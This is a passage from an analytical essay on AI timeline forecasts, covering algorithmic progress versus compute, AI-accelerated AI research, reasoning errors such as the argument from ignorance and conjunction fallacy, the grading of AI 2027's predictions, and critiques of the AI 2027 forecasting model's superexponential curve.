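Using effective compute also means assuming that an algorithmic improvement is worth the same however much compute you have. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from small language models and measuring how much more compute the models needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying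 the separate savings.

Ho's 2024 paper had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, so a large part of the gain was still unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for much of it by comparing LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The LSTM was the standard neural network for language before 2017, and the Transformer is the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at one level of accuracy and 29 times more efficient at a higher level that required more compute. When they extended this trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimated a far larger advantage.

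On that reconstruction, algorithms improved 3,360-fold in total, or about 2.1-fold a year. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Both changes help more at larger scales, so much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries may have been companies getting more out of these two changes as they bought more computers.

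The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. If a series of models shared the same modern design and each was trained with more compute than the last, their algorithms would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme formula for this situation: capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. With compute at 10 and quality at 100, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing, while ten times more compute raises capability to 100 × 100 = 10,000. Under the usual formula, either change would multiply capability by ten.

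If something like this is true, compute limits progress even more than Cotra and Davidson supposed, and a shortage of it would slow software progress too. But there are good reasons to doubt it. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and extrapolated the results over several orders of magnitude. Their study also stops in 2023, before models that reason at length appeared. And researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a field with fixed compute might look for a different kind of algorithm and find it.

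### Will the compute keep coming?

For now, the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who use this estimate, list power, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits. AI companies have increased their revenue about threefold a year but fund most of their spending with outside investment, so growth also depends on investors staying optimistic. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

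Some limits are too distant to affect the next decade. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles roughly every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A commenter on Cotra's hardware forecast calculated that by about 2080, a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year. The trend must end well before then, but it could easily last another ten years.

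Suppose instead that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year for four years and then stops. If software keeps improving threefold a year, effective compute grows by 7.0 rather than 10.3 orders of magnitude in ten years, and the even spread gives a 35% rather than 52% chance of AGI. If 88% of the software progress depends on growing compute and stops with it, the gain is 4.5 orders of magnitude and the chance is 22%.

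Assuming that both growth rates continue for ten years can therefore more than double the near-term probability. Five-year forecasts are less vulnerable, because a stall in the fourth year would have little time to affect them.

### AI as its own researcher

AI might get around some of these limits by doing the research itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, where progress keeps speeding up without more people or computers. They multiply three numbers: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates.

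They set the first number at 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. They set the last at 6.5, so the remaining number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

As a rough check, they start from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and they think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They also expect the gain per point to be rising.

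The threshold depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research inputs still grow threefold, the first number becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. With Gundlach's figure of 1.6-fold, the threshold rises to 36%. Growth in research inputs has probably sped up too, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI, for example, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but we can't yet use it to tell which side of the threshold we are on.

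More direct tests have had mixed results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and that the models could spend up to $10,000. The models found some improvements cheaply, but their progress mostly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such a system to a robot that helps pick apples but can only reach the low ones.

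On the other side, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Two of the economists behind the 15% threshold wrote in a 2026 note for METR that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

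Even a real acceleration might be narrow. AI could get much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result within hours, and stay mediocre at work where good feedback is rare. Compute would then have been enough to automate much of AI research but not to produce transformative AI.

### How to tell if something else is scarce

In the production function, doubling the input that limits progress raises output much more than doubling the other. For example, when compute has grown tenfold, the other input hasn't grown and ρ is −1, doubling compute again raises output by only 5%, while doubling the other input raises it by 83%. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Budgets are also evidence, since a company that spends sensibly will put more money into whatever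 is holding it back. One 2024 estimate put researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of developing a model, so compute was not the only large expense even then.

The most convincing evidence that compute isn't the limit would be a few years in which progress on a wide range of practical work slowed while physical compute for both training and experiments kept growing about threefold a year. If companies that spent more on data or expert feedback then pulled ahead of rivals with more chips, it would be hard to argue that compute was still the limit. A slowdown during a chip or power shortage wouldn't be evidence against compute as the limit, because people who hold that view would expect it.

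## Does a fast scenario gain probability because nothing has ruled it out?

Many people come to expect early transformative AI (TAI) because somebody has described step by step how it could arrive by a certain year, and nobody can show that it won't. Critics object that these people then move from "we cannot rule out TAI by that year" to "TAI by that year has a substantial probability" without acknowledging the change. This is an argument from ignorance, because it treats the lack of a disproof as evidence.

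Nobody can rule out that TAI will arrive in 2028, or that it will take until 2090. If that were enough to make a scenario highly probable, then arrival in 2028, in 2090 and in each year in between would all be highly probable, and the probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

### From not knowing to a number

Scott Alexander comes close to this mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about the opposite mistake. He is replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee where a technology as radical as AI will lead, and that we should go ahead with it. Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He thinks people made the same mistake about timelines for years, because they had no idea when AI would arrive and should therefore have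 allowed that it might be soon.

He imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what was about to happen, but it would be odd to feel safe. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, of which killing everybody is only one, and put the risk at 1%. That figure follows only if all hundred are equally likely, and the same method could make the risk as small as you like with a longer list.

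Near the end, Alexander writes that anyone with "total uncertainty about a statement" should give it a probability of 50%. This rule can't work for dates. It gives 50% to TAI by 2030 and 50% to TAI by 2040, which leaves no chance of TAI arriving in between. As with the list of alien motives, the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. But Alexander wants people who prefer some other number to argue for it, and isn't using the rule to forecast anything. He says his own 33% chance of human extinction from AI comes from thinking about the question a lot.

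Most proponents ask only that skeptics give reasons for dismissing a fast scenario. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it a clear mistake not to have "an importantly non-zero chance" of superintelligence in 2027. But he also worried that some people had started treating it as "a baseline scenario rather than a possibility", which is the step critics object to.

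Quoted out of context, Karnofsky can seem to argue that a fast scenario gains probability because nothing has ruled it out. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he writes that because AI research is so young, the possibility that TAI is easy "is still open". He is summarising Davidson's report there, and the 8% he takes from it depends on a prior and a count of failures, so anyone who disputes the 8% has to dispute those inputs.

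### What survival is worth

Suppose a fast scenario starts with a probability of 10% and implies a 20% chance that TAI would have arrived by now. Under the rival views, TAI had no chance of arriving this early. It hasn't arrived, so the scenario keeps four-fifths of its 10%, while the rivals keep all of their 90%. The scenario's probability therefore falls to 8/98, or about 8%, even though nothing has ruled it out.

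The fact that TAI hasn't arrived can raise a scenario's probability only by lowering the probability of even faster ones. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, and *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false. Only people who took Musk's date seriously now have some probability to move from it to later years, including 2027.

A fast scenario gains probability relative to slower ones only when something happens that was more likely under the fast scenario. If the fast scenario starts at 8%, an event that had a 60% chance under it and a 20% chance under the slower ones raises it to 21%. If the event had a 50% chance under the slower ones, the fast scenario rises only to about 9%.

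Surviving criticism works the same way. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky describes how he and his colleagues tested the hypothesis that this could be the most important century for humanity, largely because of AI. They wrote technical reports, commissioned outside reviews and looked for fatal flaws. He thinks the hypothesis survived, and he now believes it more strongly.

It is reasonable to raise the probability of a fast scenario because reviewers haven't refuted it if they would probably have found a flaw. Suppose you start at 15% and think they had a 50% chance of exposing the hypothesis if it were false. Their failure to do so raises your probability to 26%. If they had only a 10% chance, it rises to 16%. Karnofsky considers the possibility that the people with the best counterarguments find the whole idea too silly to engage with, in which case the lack of a refutation is very weak evidence.

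### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), the best-known fast scenario, is unusually easy to check. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain whose AIs get better and better at AI research, going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Before superintelligence arrives, the story splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down. According to a note on the page, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year, and their medians were somewhat later.

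Kokotajlo's organisation marked its own work in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities went at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Some of the individual results show why a single number is hard to interpret:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened | Respondents to a separate forecasting survey |
|---|---|---|---|
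| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025, 81% by the end of the year | 88% by the end of the year |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | underestimated AI companies' combined revenue about twofold |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 | no figure given |
| The leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months | no figure given |

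The 65% is an average across categories. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them are about compute, and the authors care more about what AI systems can do. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was slightly ahead of a typical run of their forecasting model that matches the scenario. It was only two-thirds as fast as the curve they originally published, but that curve contained an error.

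The scenario's prediction of how much AI would speed up research got one of the worst grades. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was helping at the start. That starting estimate was an educated guess, so the grade is partly a comparison of one guess with another.

The authors also thought most of their qualitative predictions were on pace, but some of these were very safe. For example, they admit that a passage about how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. Everyone would have given it close to a 100% chance, so its accuracy is no reason to prefer the scenario to any other view of AI.

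By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had reviewed the predictions again and estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

### What the rivals expected

A grade of 65% or 80% measures how closely the scenario has matched events so far. To judge how much more likely the scenario has become, we also need to know what people with other views would have predicted.

The scenario predicted revenue better than the survey respondents, who guessed far too low. Everybody was too optimistic about SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, so benchmark results do distinguish to some extent between their forecasts and those of people with longer timelines.

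But Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, if they think the scores are a poor guide to how close AGI is. It considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the company Mechanize. If both would have made the same predictions for 2025, no result from that year could favour one's view over the other's.

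In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a post predicting five years of AI progress, and Alexander was impressed by how much of it came true. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists some misses. The United States restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half earlier than Kokotajlo expected, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted didn't come. His overall record is a good reason to listen to him about where current trends are heading. It's weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research, because no forecaster has a record on that.

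Suppose a reader gives a 40% chance that AI keeps the scenario's pace until 2027 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it then reaches superintelligence within the year. The chance of both is 10%. Even if all the scenario's predictions for the early years proved correct, that would rise only to 25%, because the reader would still give a 25% chance to the second step.

The authors turn the grade into a new date by stretching the scenario's timeline. At 65% of the original pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. With an allowance for slower growth in compute and staff, it falls between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The authors also check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but the multiplier can't show that. A pace of 30% would, by the same arithmetic, put the jump between 2031 and 2034 without changing the sequence of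 events.

### A test of the later steps

The first serious evidence about the later part of the scenario came in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From this they calculate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario.

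Less than three months earlier, the forecasters' model had put the chance of so large a speedup by November below 4%, even in Kokotajlo's version, which was the most aggressive. All of the forecasters now expect that 2027 will see an AI researcher that a company would choose over a team of the best humans working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, whereas the curve Ord used for Kokotajlo had a median of 2030. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress much.

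This is much better evidence than the fact that the scenario hasn't been ruled out, because such a speedup was presumably unlikely under rival scenarios. Its strength depends mainly on whether the estimate is right. Suppose the scenario starts at 10% and made the speedup 40% likely by now, while its rivals made it 4% likely. A perfect measurement of the speedup would raise the scenario's probability to 53%. If there is a one in five chance of getting such a high estimate when the true speedup is smaller, the probability rises only to 20%. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the possibility of error matters a lot.

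Other data from the same month suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam looked at how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* implies, and the gap was widening. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Research at Anthropic could still be speeding up while AI remains bad at long, messy jobs, but the scenario also requires AI to get good at those jobs.

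### Why a detailed story feels likely

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In this error, called the conjunction fallacy, the extra detail makes the description fit Linda better, and people mistake the better fit for a higher probability.

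A scenario is a long series of such details. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote that scenario, says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail is valuable even when the particular story is unlikely.

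The AI critic Gary Marcus makes a similar point in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He allows a very small probability that events go exactly as the scenario describes and a vastly higher one that they don't. The same is true of a detailed story in which AI stalls until 2060. TAI could also arrive in 2027 by a route that nobody wrote down, so TAI arriving that year is more probable than the scenario.

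Adding details can also make a general claim seem more probable. Support theory, which Tversky developed with Derek Koehler in the 1990s, holds that people judge the probability of a description rather than the event itself. If you ask people separately about deaths from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, their estimates tend to add up to more than the estimate people give for "natural causes". This is called the unpacking effect, and it happens because breaking an event into parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked.

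A reader who has just seen five ways to build TAI by 2030 will probably think "TAI by 2030" is more likely than before. Some of that increase may be justified if the reader had overlooked some of them. A simple check is to spend as long listing ways that TAI might not arrive by 2030, such as a shortage of chips, a lack of training data, a war or new laws, and then see whether the probabilities of the two outcomes still add up to 100%. People have written far more vivid stories about fast scenarios, so most readers have only considered that side in detail.

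### Who has to prove what?

When people find TAI this century too wild to believe, Karnofsky asks where their doubt comes from. He thinks it usually starts from a simple way of looking at things that makes the claim seem very unlikely. For example, most start-ups don't become Google, so a founder needs good reasons to expect that theirs will.

He then tries several such starting points on AI. If humanity has thousands of centuries ahead of it, the chance that any one of them is the most important seems tiny. He argues that we live unusually early and in a period of unusually fast change, which raises the chance for our century to about 1 in 1,000. That is still roughly a hundred times lower than his own estimate, so he accepts that he has to justify the difference. Davidson's 8% by 2036 is much closer to Karnofsky's figure of over 10% for the same date, so far less additional evidence is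 needed to reach it.

Of his starting points, he says economic growth makes him most sceptical of TAI by 2036 or earlier, because the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries. He answers that growth sped up over the longer run of history, which makes another acceleration this century more plausible, but this is only weak support for one in the next ten years.

Karnofsky's last argument is that general scepticism is dangerous. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and a rule such as "never believe wild claims" would guarantee that they fail to recognise it. This is a good argument against dismissing TAI without looking at the evidence, but it doesn't establish how likely TAI is. A sceptic could do everything Karnofsky asks, examine the evidence carefully, and still give TAI a 2% probability.

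He also argues that it is worth acting before experts agree, because waiting could do too much harm. That argument is about how to act on a given probability. In the discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one participant warned that even a 10% chance of TAI this decade might not justify the money going to AI safety, if the same money could have paid for nuclear disarmament. The two could agree on the 10% and still disagree about what to do.

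### What would count against short timelines?

The width of a broad forecast is meant to make it honest, but it also makes the forecast hard to refute by waiting. Ord gives TAI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If you start out finding his forecast and a sceptic's 1% equally credible, five years without TAI would lower your confidence in Ord's forecast only from 50% to 45%, because he too thought TAI would probably take longer.

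The 2025 essay *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested that if the world felt much the same in 2028, people who worry about AI doom should stop and seriously reconsider. Its author expected people to say then that timelines were a little longer than they had thought but that AGI was still just around the corner. He added that if the predictions in *AI 2027* failed, someone could argue that they would have come true had the scenario not become so famous. A friend of his had compared talk of AI risk to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever.

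Most people who answered the essay's author thought 2028 was the wrong year. One wrote that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032–2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would leave about 80% of registered forecasts unaffected. The author hadn't known that. Almost everything he heard was about the next few years, which suggests that the boldest forecasts had spread most widely.

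Other participants in the discussion proposed better tests. One expected growth in compute to slow substantially by around 2030 if TAI hadn't arrived, and suggested 2032 or 2034 as a checkpoint. If the fastest period of growth ends without TAI, people who expected that growth to produce it should move their forecasts later. Another thought there could be signs by 2027–2028, if companies showed no interest in building five-gigawatt training systems.

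One participant instead believed that a single clever insight could close at least half the remaining distance to AGI. The essay's author replied that people had feared something like this for as long as he had been in the community. No single year of slow progress can disprove this belief, but it can be tested once someone gives the insight a yearly probability. If that probability were 10%, the chance of going fifteen years without the insight would be only 21%, and anyone who still believed in the 10% after that would need a new reason.

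The AI Futures Project has said more than most about what it expects. In early 2026 it listed figures to watch for that year, including $55 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company and, by the end of the year, AI that succeeds 80% of the time on coding tasks about three working weeks long. It also warned that these figures probably wouldn't settle whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. It pushed its forecasts back during 2025 and brought them forward in 2026.

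Not all of those changes came from tests set in advance. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) explained why they now expected AI to replace software engineers sooner. Most of their reasons were new measurements. But Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the task length AI would need to manage, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change may well have been right, but a critic couldn't have checked it against anything he had said before.

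Some rival forecasters have now made dated predictions too. The essay *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of that year, while Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to have overtaken the best human researchers by then. If companies or governments deliberately slow AI down before that, the faster forecast will go untested, because it applies only if they don't.

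## Did the AI 2027 forecasting model build in a short timeline?

The *AI 2027* story came with a forecasting model, which many readers took as a reason to believe the story's dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses the model to estimate when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and is efficient enough that the company could run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. The simulations gave medians of 2027 or 2028, and some of the 80% intervals ran past 2040.

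In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. Lifland and his colleagues published a full reply that December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The main dispute is about a curve that can hardly produce a late date, whatever its inputs.

### What METR measures

The model starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks and then gives AI systems the same tasks. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes at a stated success rate. In early 2025 the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Horizons at a 50% success rate are about five times longer.

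How fast horizons double depends on which data you use:

| Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 50% horizon, 2019–2025 | 7 months |
| 80% horizon, 2019–2025 | 7.5 months |
| 50% horizon, from 2024 (few models) | 3.5 months |
| SWE-bench Verified, from late 2023 | 2.5 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic weighed these up and chose 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9.

METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its present tasks. It measures a horizon by finding where an AI's success rate drops off as tasks get longer, so it needs plenty of tasks that the AI usually fails. According to Lifland's December reply, no task in the suite took people more than about 30 hours, which is less than one doubling above 16.

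### From fifteen minutes to a superhuman coder

The simpler of the two methods in *Timelines Forecast* extends the trend from 15 minutes to whatever horizon a superhuman coder would need. It then adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

Nobody knows what time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median estimate was ten years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was about a month and a half. Lifland set his that high partly because real projects give less feedback than METR's tasks, and because the people METR timed were not the best experts.

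Lifland put more weight on the second method. It extends the trend only to tasks that take a few weeks, then adds a separate amount of time for each ability the benchmark doesn't measure, such as handling very large codebases or working from a vague description without tests. The median estimates for these additions total about 25 months for Lifland, 17 for Jurkovic and 62 for forecasters from the company FutureSearch. With the same method, Lifland reached a median of 2028, Jurkovic 2027 and FutureSearch 2032.

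Both methods run thousands of simulations, drawing most of the inputs at random from the forecasters' ranges. Each simulation also follows one of three curves. Lifland gave a weight of 45% to a constant doubling time, 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to one on which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%.

The model also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research, so progress accelerates in calendar time even in the runs with a "constant" doubling time. Titotal objected to calling these runs exponential, and Lifland and Jurkovic later added a clarification.

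### A curve that runs out of time

Titotal mainly criticized the curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. The doublings take 6, 5.4, 4.86 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. After five years the horizon has doubled infinitely many times, and the formula gives no meaningful answer beyond that point. The model's first doubling takes 4.5 months, so its series adds up to 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite around January 2029, even if AI does nothing to speed up the research.

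The starting horizon doesn't appear in that sum. Suppose the best AI of April 2025 could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes. It would need 36 extra doublings to reach Lifland's ten-year horizon. These would delay the superhuman coder by more than 13 years if the doubling time were constant, but by only eight months if it shrank with each doubling.

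The curve does the same thing to uncertainty about the finish line. The author calculated how many months each curve takes to get from 15 minutes to the low end, median and high end of Lifland's range, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and no speedup from AI research:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Each 10% shorter | Constant | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.3 | 28 | 42 | 64 |
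| 10 years | 16.3 | 37 | 73 | 168 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 41 | 104 | 365 |

On the shrinking curve, moving from Lifland's lowest requirement to his highest changes the timeline by only 13 months, even though the highest is 15,000 times the lowest. The wide range therefore allows for less uncertainty about timing than it seems to.

Sampling the doubling time doesn't fix this either. Across the 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 25 to 90 months. Nine out of ten runs on this curve therefore reach an infinite horizon by October 2032, however hard superhuman coding turns out to be. The long right tail in the published forecast must come mostly from the other two curves and from the time needed to make the AI cheap. The final distribution looks very uncertain, even though nearly half of the runs behind it had almost no room for a late date.

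Lifland has a good reply to the point about starting values. He thinks the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. By that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would take about 16 years to double it once and 163 years to reach an infinite horizon. The absurd result came from lowering the starting horizon without lengthening the first doubling time.

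But this doesn't justify the 45 months. For a forecaster in April 2025, the date of infinity still depended on just two numbers, the current doubling time and the 10%. The doubling time had some data behind it, but the 10% was a guess, and the original simulation used exactly that value every time. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response to titotal's critique, mentions that its author had also found the curve suspicious and had already tried running the code with the curve's probability set to about zero.

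### Does the model fit the past?

Titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the time horizons METR had already measured. With the research speedups included, the curve with shrinking doubling times fit badly. The model also implied that, a few years earlier, AI had been slowing research down.

Part of the problem was a bug in how the code calculated research speed at the halfway point to a superhuman coder. Lifland estimated that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The code took the geometric mean of these two speeds, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains over normal speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a research speed of 1.87. Fixing the bug made the simpler method's median nine months later.

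It also made the shrinking curve fit the past much better, while the constant doubling time fit the earliest models worse. Lifland says the good fit was largely luck, since nobody had checked it before publishing. He also gives less weight to the earliest models, because METR tested them on a different kind of task. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* agrees with him here and argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

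Even a good fit to past data would do little to show that a forecast is right. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. Lifland and his colleagues agreed that many different curves fit the data.

New results didn't help much at first. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, that is a doubling time of seven months, in line with the long-run trend. Lifland gets about four months by measuring from 1 April, the date he gives for the forecasting model's publication. He seems to have miscounted the time from 1 April to 7 August as 3.2 months instead of 4.2, so the doubling time should be about 5.3 months.

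### Are there good reasons to expect a bend?

With so little data, the case for an upward bend rests mostly on argument. The most intuitive reason is that better AI will speed up AI research. There is separate evidence about this speedup, some of it now quite strong, but the speedup can't justify the bend because the model already counts it elsewhere. The 10% figure is meant to describe how horizons would grow without it.

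*Timelines Forecast* originally gave another reason, which Lifland and Jurkovic have since withdrawn. GPT-4 was reportedly released seven months after its main training ended, and Grok 3 only one month after. Lifland and Jurkovic took this as a sign that progress was speeding up more than the release dates showed. Titotal pointed out that it means the opposite, because the shorter delay for the later model puts the two further apart in training than in release, so progress was slower than the release dates suggested.

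The strongest remaining argument is that horizons can't keep doubling at a constant rate if an AI that beats people at tasks of every length is possible with finite compute. METR defines horizons by how long tasks take people, so such an AI would have an infinite horizon, which constant doubling would never reach.

Titotal thought an infinite horizon made no sense, since a person with unlimited time could do an enormous amount. Lifland responded by imagining human coders who work 100 times as fast. Suppose an ordinary coder has a 2% chance of finishing some very long task. If the fast coder can make a hundred independent attempts and tell which worked, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%, above METR's 80% bar. Lifland isn't sure that real tasks would allow this, but it makes infinite horizons easier to believe in.

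Even if he is right, the argument implies very little about the next few years. Horizons could double at a steady pace until 2050 and only then shoot upwards. Lifland thinks such a sudden change is unlikely, but *Timelines Forecast* says it is unclear how much the argument supports an upward bend in the trend over the range the forecast covers. The argument also won't persuade anyone who doubts that present methods will lead to an AI that outperforms people at everything.

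The other argument is that short tasks mostly test specialized knowledge, while long ones depend more on planning, breaking a problem into parts and noticing mistakes. Lifland thinks these skills carry over from one long task to another, so an AI that can manage a one-year project should need relatively little further improvement to manage a two-year one. Titotal suspects that long tasks are harder for AI in particular, because it has far fewer worked examples to learn from.

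This is a reasonable hypothesis, and evidence for it wouldn't depend on already expecting AGI soon. But Lifland expects the effect to become substantial only when tasks take weeks or months, whereas the shrinking curve starts bending at 15 minutes.

If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one week, and only then starts shrinking by 10% per doubling, the horizon takes about 60 months to reach ten years. If the shrinking starts at a one-month horizon, it takes 65. The original curve took 37 months and a constant doubling time takes 73, so most of the time saved came from shrinking the doubling time at horizons under a week, where Lifland's own argument gives little reason to expect it. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what this implied for the model, he also found the curve too aggressive at short horizons, but he kept it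 because he couldn't find a better one that was as simple.

His argument also applies mainly to tasks that METR can't yet test. Of the 16 doublings between 15 minutes and ten years, about nine lie beyond the 30-hour limit.

### How the forecast moved

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, a month before the critique appeared, after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. The biggest change, which better reflected how discoveries get harder to find, added 13 months to the median of the simpler method. Delaying the bend in many runs added five months. Letting the 10% vary added only one month, so treating it as certain had shortened the forecast much less than the shape of the curve had.

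After those changes and the bug fix, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Nearly all of the big errors had made the superhuman coder look closer, whereas the big errors in Bio Anchors had made TAI look further away.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model at the end of 2025. It still extends METR's trend, but it measures progress in effective compute instead of months and allows growth in computing and staff to slow down. Each doubling of the time horizon still takes less time than the last, but the median reduction is smaller, at 8%. If progress were steady and the first doubling took 4.5 months, the time horizon would become infinite after 56 months instead of 45. Users can also choose one of the other curves.

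The new model's median date for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 for the old one. AI Futures Project says that better modelling, especially of how AI speeds up research, changed its views more than any new evidence did. This means the original date had depended heavily on how the team built the model.

Lifland then used his judgement to move the new model's median for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo adjusted the model's result to be earlier, because he found it hard to believe that full automation of coding was more than five years away. But he mostly deferred to the model, and so moved his own forecast later.

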